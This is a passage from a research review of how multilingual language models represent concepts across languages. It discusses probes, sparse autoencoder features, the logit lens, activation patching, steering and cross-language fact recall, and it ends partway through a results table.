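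Running both versions in English and Tamil would extend the human experiments to a model's internal representations. If the model computed the unstated bearing from Tamil prompts but not from equivalent English ones, it would resemble Tzeltal speakers, who routinely note bearings. If both probes were equally accurate in both languages, that would suggest the model converts between frames of reference regardless of the input language.

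The closest published work is *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, which fitted spatial probes in English, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R² is the share of the variation the probe explains, so 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe reads | English | Chinese | Arabic |
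|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one object relative to another | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Coordinates after a series of moves | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Heading after a series of turns | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Probes read the first two properties best at layer 19 or 20 in all three languages. This fits a shared representation, but it also fits three separate ones at the same depth, because each language had its own probe. The probes could not read the heading, which is a problem for rotation tasks because they depend on which way the person faces. The model also answered the heading questions at close to chance, so it probably never worked out the heading, though larger or newer models may.

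Researchers have been probing geography for longer, though mostly with English prompts. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) put 39,504 place names into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict latitude and longitude. *More than Correlation* (2023) kept the prompt in English but wrote each city's name in its original language. A probe could then place a city in Japan by detecting Japanese characters, even if the model stored no information about the city. A cleaner test would fit the probe on English names and evaluate it on the Arabic names of other cities.

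*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines another problem, which is that longitude wraps around. Places at 179° east and 179° west are close together, but their longitudes are at opposite ends of the scale, so a probe that predicts longitude as a single number will treat them as far apart. Compass headings also wrap around, so researchers usually predict the cosine and sine of the angle instead.

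### Neurons that respond to one language

Other methods look for the parts of a model that are specific to a language. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, which is active for some tokens and not for others. One common measure takes the share of tokens in each language that activate the neuron and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. It then calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

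which is low when one language dominates. A neuron that is active for 40 percent of Hindi tokens and 1 percent of English and French tokens has an entropy of 0.22. If it were equally active in all three, the entropy would be 1.10.

Many low-entropy "Hindi neurons" seem to respond to the script or to particular tokens, so they are weak evidence for a separate Hindi world model and reveal little about how the model represents a cup north of a plate. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters and repeated the search for language-specific neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters had almost none of these neurons in common. Across languages with non-Latin scripts, the overlap was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the romanized text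 also shared almost none with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed which neurons were language-specific much less.

The counts also depend on the cutoff for calling a neuron language-specific. Because the search selects neurons that differ between languages, it will find some even in a model that shares nearly everything else.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), it approximates an activation h as

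h ≈ Σ a_f d_f + b,

where each d_f is a fixed direction, a_f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, but at most a few hundred are active at once. The hope is that each has one meaning, such as "flower" or "end of a question", which makes it possible to list the features that two languages have in common.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compares the features active in Gemma-3-27B for 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two native scripts, so the same sentence can appear in Cyrillic or Latin letters. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either.

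| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The overlap of 0.39 between English and Russian compares with 0.63 for a paraphrase within English. With 0.13 as the baseline, the probe calculation gives (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.63 − 0.13), or 52 percent. The true share is probably higher, because two unrelated English sentences should overlap by more than 0.13, and subtracting that higher baseline from 0.63 would make the denominator smaller. A good part of what these features capture therefore carries over from English to Russian.

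Karne counted every active feature and found that changing the script made little difference, while Verma and colleagues looked only at language-specific units and found that nearly all of them changed. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Serbian readers also use both Cyrillic and Latin scripts, whereas software produced the romanized Hindi, which may look unlike anything in the training data.

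Features shared across languages don't always represent shared meaning. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the most consistently shared features included some for the periods and colons just before an answer. Karne's baseline of unrelated sentences should remove most of this effect, because those sentences also end in punctuation. A feature that seems to be missing in one language may also exist in the model but be absent from the autoencoder's dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent the features of other languages poorly.

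Feature labels can also be unreliable across languages. Another language model usually writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Karne found that features whose labels described a meaning failed to respond to that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English. An auditor who relied on a feature labeled "deception" could miss deception in Serbian, since the label doesn't show that the feature is less reliable in that language.

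### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens takes the step that turns final activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer. If U is the model's output matrix, with one row per token, and h is the activation at a middle layer, the lens computes

p = softmax(U h),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The most probable token is what the model would have produced if the remaining layers had done nothing.

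*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training data was mostly English and only 0.13 percent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" for the model to translate. The prompts contained no English, and each correct answer was a Chinese word that is a single token and has a single-token English equivalent.

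In the 70-billion-parameter model, the lens found no meaningful word in the first 40 of 80 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar in the two smaller models and when the task was to fill in a missing word.

Training prepares only the last layer for the output step, so applying the lens to a middle layer may give results that are meaningless or biased toward common tokens. The lens also cannot detect the parts of an activation that do not affect the token scores, which may be most of the activation. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations lined up with the output tokens and found about 20 percent until layer 70, rising to about 30 percent by the end.

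### Balanced training and the division of work between layers

If the English words come from English training data, training on a more balanced mix of languages should make them less prominent. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. Cohere's Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages, and Llama 3.1-8B was trained mostly on English. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B was a Llama 2 model with extra training on Chinese.

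When translating from English to Chinese, Llama favored English words until the final layers, while the Chinese model favored Chinese words through most layers. Between layers 20 and 27, Aya gave noticeable probability to several languages, most of all English but also Japanese, which was not part of the task. Some of the Japanese probability could come from the many characters Japanese shares with Chinese, although the dataset was designed to limit overlapping tokens. Schut and colleagues likewise found fewer English words in the middle layers of a larger Aya model than in those of Gemma 2.

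Trinley and colleagues also searched Aya for the 1,000 neurons that best identified each of several mixtures of two languages. These neurons were concentrated in layers 27 to 31, at the end of the model, whereas earlier work on other models had found such neurons at both ends. Because the researchers fixed the number at 1,000 in advance, the result shows where these neurons are but not how many the model has.

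The location fits the account in *LINGUAMAP*, where Tamo and colleagues propose that early layers bring different languages into a common form, middle layers work on the task, and late layers choose the words of the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes much the same three stages in a small Llama model, using circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another from layer to layer.

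Tamo and colleagues tested the last part of this account by retraining only the final layers. Before retraining, Qwen-3-32B often solved a problem but replied in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the exam question was in another language, only 8 percent of its replies matched the question's language. Retraining the last two layers on about 2,000 examples raised this to 99.6 percent, and accuracy rose from 60.5 to 74.4 percent. Retraining randomly chosen layers also fixed the language of most replies but reduced accuracy to 1.7 percent. The middle layers stayed as similar across languages as before, so the final layers can control the output language without disturbing the rest of the model.

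### English constructions in other languages

An English-centered model should also make English-like errors in its output. English speakers "play the cello", but French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello". A model that copied the English construction would write *Je joue le violoncelle*. In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built CALQUE, a benchmark of 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages. Each pair contains a natural sentence and a literal rendering of another language's construction, and native speakers confirmed that the natural sentence was better.

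CALQUE uses a model's probabilities for whole sentences and adjusts them for length and for rare words. For a sentence S with |S| tokens, the score is

SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log p_uni(S)) / |S|,

where p_uni is the probability that the words would have based on their individual frequencies alone. The model fails an item if the literal rendering gets the higher score.

Nakai and colleagues tested 39 models, 28 of them English-centric. Those 28 preferred the natural construction much more reliably in English than in the other languages. Models with more training in a particular language did better in that language, but most of them still did best in English. Size made little difference, so building larger models may not remove the problem.

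Some languages might be harder than others, so Nakai and colleagues also compared literal renderings from different languages within Japanese. The models had more trouble rejecting constructions borrowed from English than those borrowed from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that English influences the output, but weaker evidence about internal states because, as with "front" in Hausa, the pattern could come from training text translated literally from English.

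### English words or concepts close to English

When the lens shows "flower" halfway through a translation from French to Chinese, the model may have translated the French word into English and may later translate the English word into Chinese. Many people describe this as thinking in English. Wendler and colleagues prefer another interpretation, in which the model has reached a concept of a flower that belongs to no language, and "flower" is the nearest word to that concept.

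A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how the second reading could produce the same result. The first number represents the concept "flower" and the second represents the language, with positive values for English and negative values for Chinese. The output row for the English word "flower" is (0.9, 0.3), and the row for the Chinese word is (0.6, −0.8). A middle state of (1, 0) encodes the concept but no language, yet it gives the English word a score of 0.9 and the Chinese word 0.6. If later layers change the state to (1, −1), the scores become 0.6 and 1.4, so the Chinese word now scores higher. The lens would show the English word first and the Chinese word second, even though the model never represented an English word.

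Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different methods to the same activations in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than did a method that represents each language's activations as a cloud and checks which cloud a new activation falls into. The gap was especially large for models such as Llama 3.1. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, also favored the languages of the task.

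None of the three can settle the question. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may miss a real English stage. The clouds come from text in each input language, so they may reflect little more than which language the model has just read. Still, the English result depends so much on the method that it is weak evidence that a model thinks in English.

The effect of balanced training doesn't distinguish the two readings either. With less English data, a model might translate into English less often, or its concepts might lie less close to English words. More informative tests would use English words that cover meanings another language separates. Russian, for example, has different words for light and dark blue. If a model reading Russian reduced both to the English "blue", a probe on its middle layers should be unable to tell the two shades apart. English also uses "spring"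 for both a season and a metal coil, which French calls *printemps* and *ressort*. A model that went through the English word should sometimes confuse the two when translating from French into Chinese, while one that used a concept would not have this source of error.

Current evidence favors the reading in which models use concepts that lie close to English, at least for Llama 2 and similar models. Most of the middle-layer activation in these models does not correspond to any output word. Bloom's middle layers are also highly similar across languages, yet the lens gives English words a probability below 0.1, so a model can apparently align its languages without producing English words as an intermediate step. The two readings are not fully exclusive. A state could contain both the English word and the shade of blue, and a probe would then find the shade even if later layers used only the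 word.

### Information that is present but not used

A model counts as having a world model only if it uses the information it encodes, and a probe cannot show whether it does. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the probe recovered relative positions slightly better from Llama-3-8B-Instruct than from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (R² of 0.38 against 0.37 in English). Yet Qwen answered 49 percent of the questions correctly and Llama only 4 percent. Llama probably failed to answer in the required format, since its score is far below what guessing would give. Either way, the positions could be partly recovered from Llama's activations but did not lead to correct answers.

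The other methods have the same limit, because a feature can be active in two languages but affect the answer in only one. In the same study, the spatial features that contributed most to the model's answers overlapped much less between languages than the most frequently active features.

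## Intervening on internal representations to test whether languages share them

An intervention can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations but keeps the prompt and weights fixed, so any change in the answer must come from the new activations. If the answer changes when the new activations come from a run in another language, the model can evidently use that language's activations in place of the original ones.

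Researchers can copy in activations from another run (activation patching), add a vector to the model's activations (steering), or trace how features influence one another and then change some of them (circuit tracing).

### Copying a concept between translation prompts

Activation patching needs two runs. In the donor run, the model reads one prompt and the researcher saves the activation at a chosen token and layer. In the recipient run, the model reads another prompt, and the researcher overwrites the activation at the matching token and layer:

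h_recipient ← h_donor

The remaining layers then compute as usual.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In one pair of prompts, the donor asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the recipient asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

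| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range of layers, the patch replaced the output language but not the concept. The last token therefore carries the output language several layers before it carries the concept.

This pattern has two possible explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might have a French version of "lemon" and a German version of "book" and translate each with a mechanism specific to that pair of languages. Averaging can tell these apart. Suppose the activation for a concept C in language L is a sum,

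z(C, L) = z_C + z_L.

If languages share the concept representation z_C, averaging over several languages preserves it and blurs only the language part. If each language encoded the concept in its own way, the average would mix these encodings and the model could not use it.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over several donor prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and whose output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then replaced the activations for the French word for "lemon" with this average at a given layer and all later ones. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the patch came from a single donor prompt. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages did not produce this increase. Averaging across languages also improved results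 in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B.

These results are hard to reconcile with a largely separate world model for each language, at least for common nouns. They don't show whether the shared concept is neutral or English-centered, because an average taken from other languages could still lie close to English.

### What later patching experiments add

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points during the pretraining of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. For most language pairs, the model translated a patched-in concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally, even early in pretraining. Patching helped most when the output was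 English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, the same order in which the three languages rank in the training data.

If the representation space were centered on English, donors that only copied English words should have worked best for every output language. They did for English output early in training, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is some evidence against an English-centered space, but the test compares one language with an average of many, and averaging may itself help.

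Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement in translation was a change in behavior. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally wrote "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney", and the patch switched it to "attorney", probably because an average over many languages keeps only the meaning they have in common. The patch also stopped the model from copying the French word *tour* into English instead of translating it as "tower". The averaged state is still usable across languages, but the higher scores Dumas and colleagues reported may not mean the model translates better.

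A patch can also succeed by supplying only the output language or the general task, without any content. *Language Defaults Before Content* tests for this by changing the donor. It takes sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copies the last-token activation from the good run into the bad one. It then repeats the patch with a donor from a different sentence, and with an average over all donors.

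In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, every donor from an English-output run switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, whichever sentence it came from. Donors from the right sentence began to do better than donors from a wrong one only at layer 17. A reading test showed the same change at layer 17, using questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Accuracy with the right donor rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with a donor from the wrong question never exceeded about 26 percent, close to chance with four options. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B also showed the language effect just before the content effect.

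Patching usually switched the output to languages other than English at later layers, around 22 to 24 in Gemma, and did so much less often. It changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44 percent of cases, and between Norwegian and Swedish in 12 percent. English therefore seems to be a default that the model can select before it has fixed a less common output language. This concerns the words the model is preparing to produce, and the content could still be language-neutral. The order in which language and concept appear may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual recall in which the concept appeared first.

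### Decoding and steering through English

Schut and colleagues studied open-ended writing in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Mixtral 8x22B and Aya 23 35B. They first had each model write 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in earlier layers than *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*.

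For Mandarin output, the English equivalent appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya, which had the most multilingual training. Averaged over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, the share was 68 percent in Mixtral and 55 percent in Llama. Some of these words are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, so the lens output could be in either language.

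Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions and articles rarely did. This matters for spatial language because many languages use prepositions or case endings to say where something is. So a model could pass through the English word "cup" but not the English word "behind".

The lens result is still a correlation, so Schut and colleagues also tried steering. Steering adds a vector v to the activation at some layer,

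h ← h + γv,

where γ sets the strength. To steer toward love, a researcher can compute v as the activation for "love" minus the activation for "hate". Schut and colleagues made topic vectors like this for 72 words from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They combined the topic vector with a second vector that encouraged the desired output language. Steering succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and had not collapsed into stuttering or nonsense.

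Topic vectors computed in English generally worked best, even when compared with vectors computed in the language of the prompt and output. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work equally well in a universal space, and conclude that the models choose topic words in a space centered on English.

The finding is also strong evidence of sharing, because an English vector could not steer Dutch text if the model represented Dutch concepts entirely separately. Another possible explanation for the advantage of English is that the models represent English sentences more accurately, so ten Dutch sentences might give a noisier estimate of the same shared direction. Computing vectors from 10, 50 and 200 sentences per language would help to distinguish the explanations. If noise is the cause, the Dutch vectors should catch up as the number of sentences grows.

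The topic vectors from different languages were fairly similar, but partly language-specific. Schut and colleagues found much the same for facts. When they mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in varying proportions, the models still answered correctly, and mostly only the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English at intermediate mixtures.

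More recent steering results don't show a consistent advantage for one source language.

- *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares vectors from one language with vectors pooled over several. Pooling helped Gemma 3 in low-resource languages but reduced success by more than 5 percent in Qwen 3.
- *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports limited effects in Qwen3-4B that varied with the language pair and with how the tokenizer split the words.
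- *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tests vectors that represent a language instead of a topic. A language's own vector gave an average score of 65.9, against 63.6 for its nearest neighbor and 62.4 for a random vector.

The last result is consistent with the others, because a vector meant to represent a language should be specific to that language. The disagreement between Gemma and Qwen is a bigger problem for any general claim about English, since both models learned from several languages but responded in opposite ways.

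### Tracing "the opposite of small"

Patching usually replaces a whole activation, which may encode the concept, the task and the language together. Circuit tracing is meant to separate them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

They trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced other features and, eventually, the answer. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, they changed groups of features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

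One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups labeled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so features active in all three languages did not always have the same influence in each.

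Lindsey and colleagues then edited each part separately:

| What they replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Features for "opposite", with features for "synonym" from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for "small", with features for "hot" from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for the prompt's language, with those for another language | The same answer in the other language |

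The first two edits are especially useful evidence because features taken from English produced the intended change in French and Chinese without switching the answer to English. But the synonym edit needed features at six times their normal strength. It began to work at about four times in all three languages, which suggests that the features fitted each language about equally well.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such sharing is by comparing the features active in paragraphs and their translations, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared many more features across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs with different scripts. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between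 languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

English still worked differently from the other languages. The shared features for largeness often directly promoted the English words "large" or "big", while producing a word in another language relied more on additional features for that language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. Their description also fits the early switch to English in Gemma.

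The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and the published cases are among the successes. It also takes the model's attention as given, without explaining it. In the "small" example, the link between "opposite" and "large" seems to run partly through attention, so the graph leaves out part of the step that produces the answer.

Claude's training data is not public, so its English default could come from the data or from something more basic. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* addresses this by training small models on different mixtures of five languages, from 90 percent English down to 20 percent, and one on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. In all the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers responded to more languages than those at either end. Shared middle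 layers therefore do not require English training data, although they may still be closer to English in a model trained mostly on English.

### Moving a scene from one language to another

None of these experiments copied the representation of a spatial scene from one language to another. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method close to the one needed. It reports that adding spatial directions to a model's activations just before the answer produced the intended relation in 100 of 100 trials for "left" and 79 of 100 for "right". A patching test could go further by checking whether activations from a scene read in English can change the model's answer about a scene read in French.

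In the English donor prompt, a person faces west with a cup on their right. In the French recipient prompt, the person also faces west, but the cup is on their left. Both prompts ask for the compass direction from the person to the cup. The correct answers are "north" and *au sud*, and neither appears in its prompt.

The researcher copies the activation at the end of the English description to the end of the French one, at one layer and all later ones. If the French answer changes to *au nord*, the patch has changed the content but not the language; if it changes to the English "north", the patch has changed both. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model can still attend to the rest of the French description.

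A score puts the result on a scale from no effect to full effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers *au nord* in 10 percent of unpatched French runs, that it answers "north" in 90 percent of English donor runs, and that patching raises *au nord* to 74 percent. Then

(74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 64 / 80 = 80 percent

of the possible effect transfers.

The missing 20 percent is not necessarily due to the difference in language, since even a patch between two French runs may be imperfect. If a French donor raised *au nord* to only 78 percent, the English donor's effect would be (74 − 10) / (78 − 10), or about 94 percent, of the French donor's. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses this kind of within-language ceiling for patches between models trained on different languages.

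Running the test in both directions, and with a third language such as Tamil, would help distinguish the hypotheses. If the languages share a neutral space, all pairs should score similarly relative to their own ceilings. If the shared space is centered on English, English donors should score higher in French than Tamil donors do. If the languages have largely separate world models, scores should be near zero.

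If the end of the description carries too little information about the scene, the researcher can patch the last token of the prompt instead, but this will probably also transfer the output language. To avoid that, the researcher can average the English activations for many "north" scenes, subtract the average for matched "south" scenes, and add the difference to the activations in the French run. The subtraction should cancel most of what is specific to English.

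### Finding which frame the copied state carries

Both people in the mirrored scene face west, so a copied "right" and a copied "north" lead to the same answer. A flipped answer therefore does not show which frame of reference was copied. Telling the two apart requires a scene in which the people face different directions.

Suppose the donor scene stays the same, with the person facing west and the cup on their right, to the north. In the new recipient scene, the person faces east and the cup is behind them, to the west. The researcher asks in separate runs which compass direction the cup is in and which side of the person's body it is on.

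| What the copied state supplies | Compass answer | Body-side answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | West | Behind |
| The compass bearing only | North | Left |
| The side of the body only | South | Right |
| The whole scene, including the way the person faces | North | Right |

Strictly, "on the person's right" is an intrinsic description, so the differing conventions for objects without a front do not affect it.

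If Tamil donors supplied the bearing and English donors supplied the side of the body, the input language would have affected which frame the model carries forward. That would resemble the difference between Tzeltal and Dutch speakers much more than a gap in accuracy would. Perhaps donors in both languages are more likely to supply the whole scene or a mixture. The model must also answer both questions well without a patch, or its errors could produce the same pattern as one of the rows.

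### Which layers and attention heads to patch

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that handle turns described in text. Their benchmark describes a person who turns two to five times in a room and sees an object after each turn. The model has to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before. People got every item right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in the internal analysis, got 48.7 percent, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B got 96.6 percent when it could reason before answering.

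In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes decoded the direction and angle of each turn almost perfectly in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states them. The person's resulting orientation was harder to decode. It emerged gradually over layers 1 to 20 and faded in layers 21 to 28.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the last turn in each description and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the altered run into the original run. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention step. The researchers held the other heads fixed and measured how far the patch moved the model's preference toward the altered answer, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale as the score above. They measured preference as the gap between the two answers' raw scores, which can detect a shift too small to change the model's answer.

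Only a few heads had a sizable effect, nearly all of them in layers 21 to 28. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads did little. One head in layer 22 attended to all the candidate objects, and heads in layers 23 and 26 focused on the one the model chose. A head in layer 27 attended to the word "unknown" and to its Chinese translation when that replaced it. This hints at a function that works across languages, but the evidence is limited to one head and one word.

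In this model, patches up to about layer 20 are the best way to move an orientation between languages, because later patches may carry only a chosen answer. The late heads are better targets for testing whether the model selects an answer in the same way in two languages. In other models, a researcher should first patch every layer on a small set of scenes, then fix the range of layers before the main test. The content effect in *Language Defaults Before Content* began between 44 and 59 percent of the way through the three models, so the equivalent layer can differ a good deal between models.

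The choice of model also matters. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* could not read a heading from the similar but text-only Qwen2.5-7B, and copying an orientation that the model never computes would be pointless. The paper also concludes that accuracy on spatial tasks is similar in English, Chinese and Arabic but depends on different internal pathways. This is the main evidence against shared spatial representations, though the prompts were written separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

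### Unnatural states, single words and small models

A patched activation may be unlike any that ordinary text would produce, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. Averaging makes vectors shorter, and Lindsey and colleagues had to push some features to six times their usual strength. To limit this problem, *Language Defaults Before Content* rescales its averages to a normal length and includes donors from unrelated sentences. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* adds random activations with the same average and spread as real ones. In the scene test, an English donor with the cup on the left should leave the French answer at *au sud*. If that donor also produces *au nord*, the patch is disrupting the model.

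Patching only part of an activation also helps. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports that replacing 92 of an activation's 4,096 dimensions recovered 40.5 percent of the effect on the output language. A patch limited to the directions that represent the cup's position would leave most of the French state unchanged.

Most concepts in these experiments are single nouns, and a model could share a representation of "lemon" across languages without sharing one of the relation between a cup and a person. Some experiments go beyond nouns by using whole-sentence translation or reading questions. Dumas and colleagues also had models write definitions of patched concepts, which were about as good as those the models wrote when given the word itself. Spatial scenes would be a harder test because the model has to keep track of who is where and which way they face.

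Like the probing studies, most of these experiments use small open models, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of two models, while Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more language-specific representations. In both comparisons, the models differ in more than size. Comparing models of several sizes trained on the same data would better isolate the effect of size, and developers of closed models could test their own systems on the same scenes.

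Even with these controls, a failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one. The information may be stored at another token or spread over several layers, so a score near zero supports separate representations only if a patch within the same language works at the same token and layer.

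## How answers about facts and values change with language

The patching experiments mostly used common nouns, which appear in the training text of every language, so they reveal little about whether a model stores facts separately for each language. Testing this requires facts that the model could have learned in only one language. Answers to questions about values and politics are harder to interpret, because many of these questions have no right answer, and answers that differ between languages need not mean that the model has failed to recall a fact.

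### Scoring consistency separately from accuracy

Cross-language consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in two languages. It depends heavily on accuracy. A model with 90 percent accuracy in each language must give the same right answer to at least 80 percent of the questions, however it stores its facts.

Some researchers count only correct answers. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, define the overlap between Japanese and English as

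overlap = |C_JA ∩ C_EN| / |C_EN|,

where C_EN is the set of questions the model gets right in English and C_JA the set it gets right in Japanese. The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Their percentages for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters work out to 252 right answers in English and 85 in Japanese, out of 1,200 questions about real people. About 64 questions were right in both. The model therefore knew in Japanese only 25 percent of what it knew in English, while 75 percent of what it knew in Japanese it also knew in English. Lasik and colleagues report the 75 percent, although their printed formula gives the 25. Their finding that consistency with English is high in every model they tested needs to be read with this in mind.

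Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, offer a better way to separate consistency from accuracy. They sort each pair of answers into one of three states (both right, one right, both wrong) and measure how often the two answers agree within each state. If a new method improves consistency only by improving accuracy, the expected rate of agreement is

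Σ P_old(same answer | state) × P_new(state).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method's paired answers agree 98 percent of the time when both are right, 4 percent when only one is right (because of grading errors) and 30 percent when both are wrong. The new method gets both right in 60 percent of pairs, one right in 20 percent and both wrong in 20 percent. If only accuracy had changed, we would expect about 66 percent agreement (0.98 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.20). If the observed figure is 70 percent, the extra 4 points are a gain in consistency that accuracy doesn't explain.

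The most interesting pairs are those in which both answers are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong birth year in Hindi and Hebrew is probably drawing on one stored belief, unless the same mistake appears in the training text of both languages.

### Recalling a fact in another language

*ECLeKTic* (2025) is a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. Each question appears in the language of its article, called the source language, and in translation into the other 11. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on these questions without web search. The last column of the table is the share of questions answered correctly in both the source language and the translation, divided by the share answered correctly in the source language.

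| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Right in both | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 53% |

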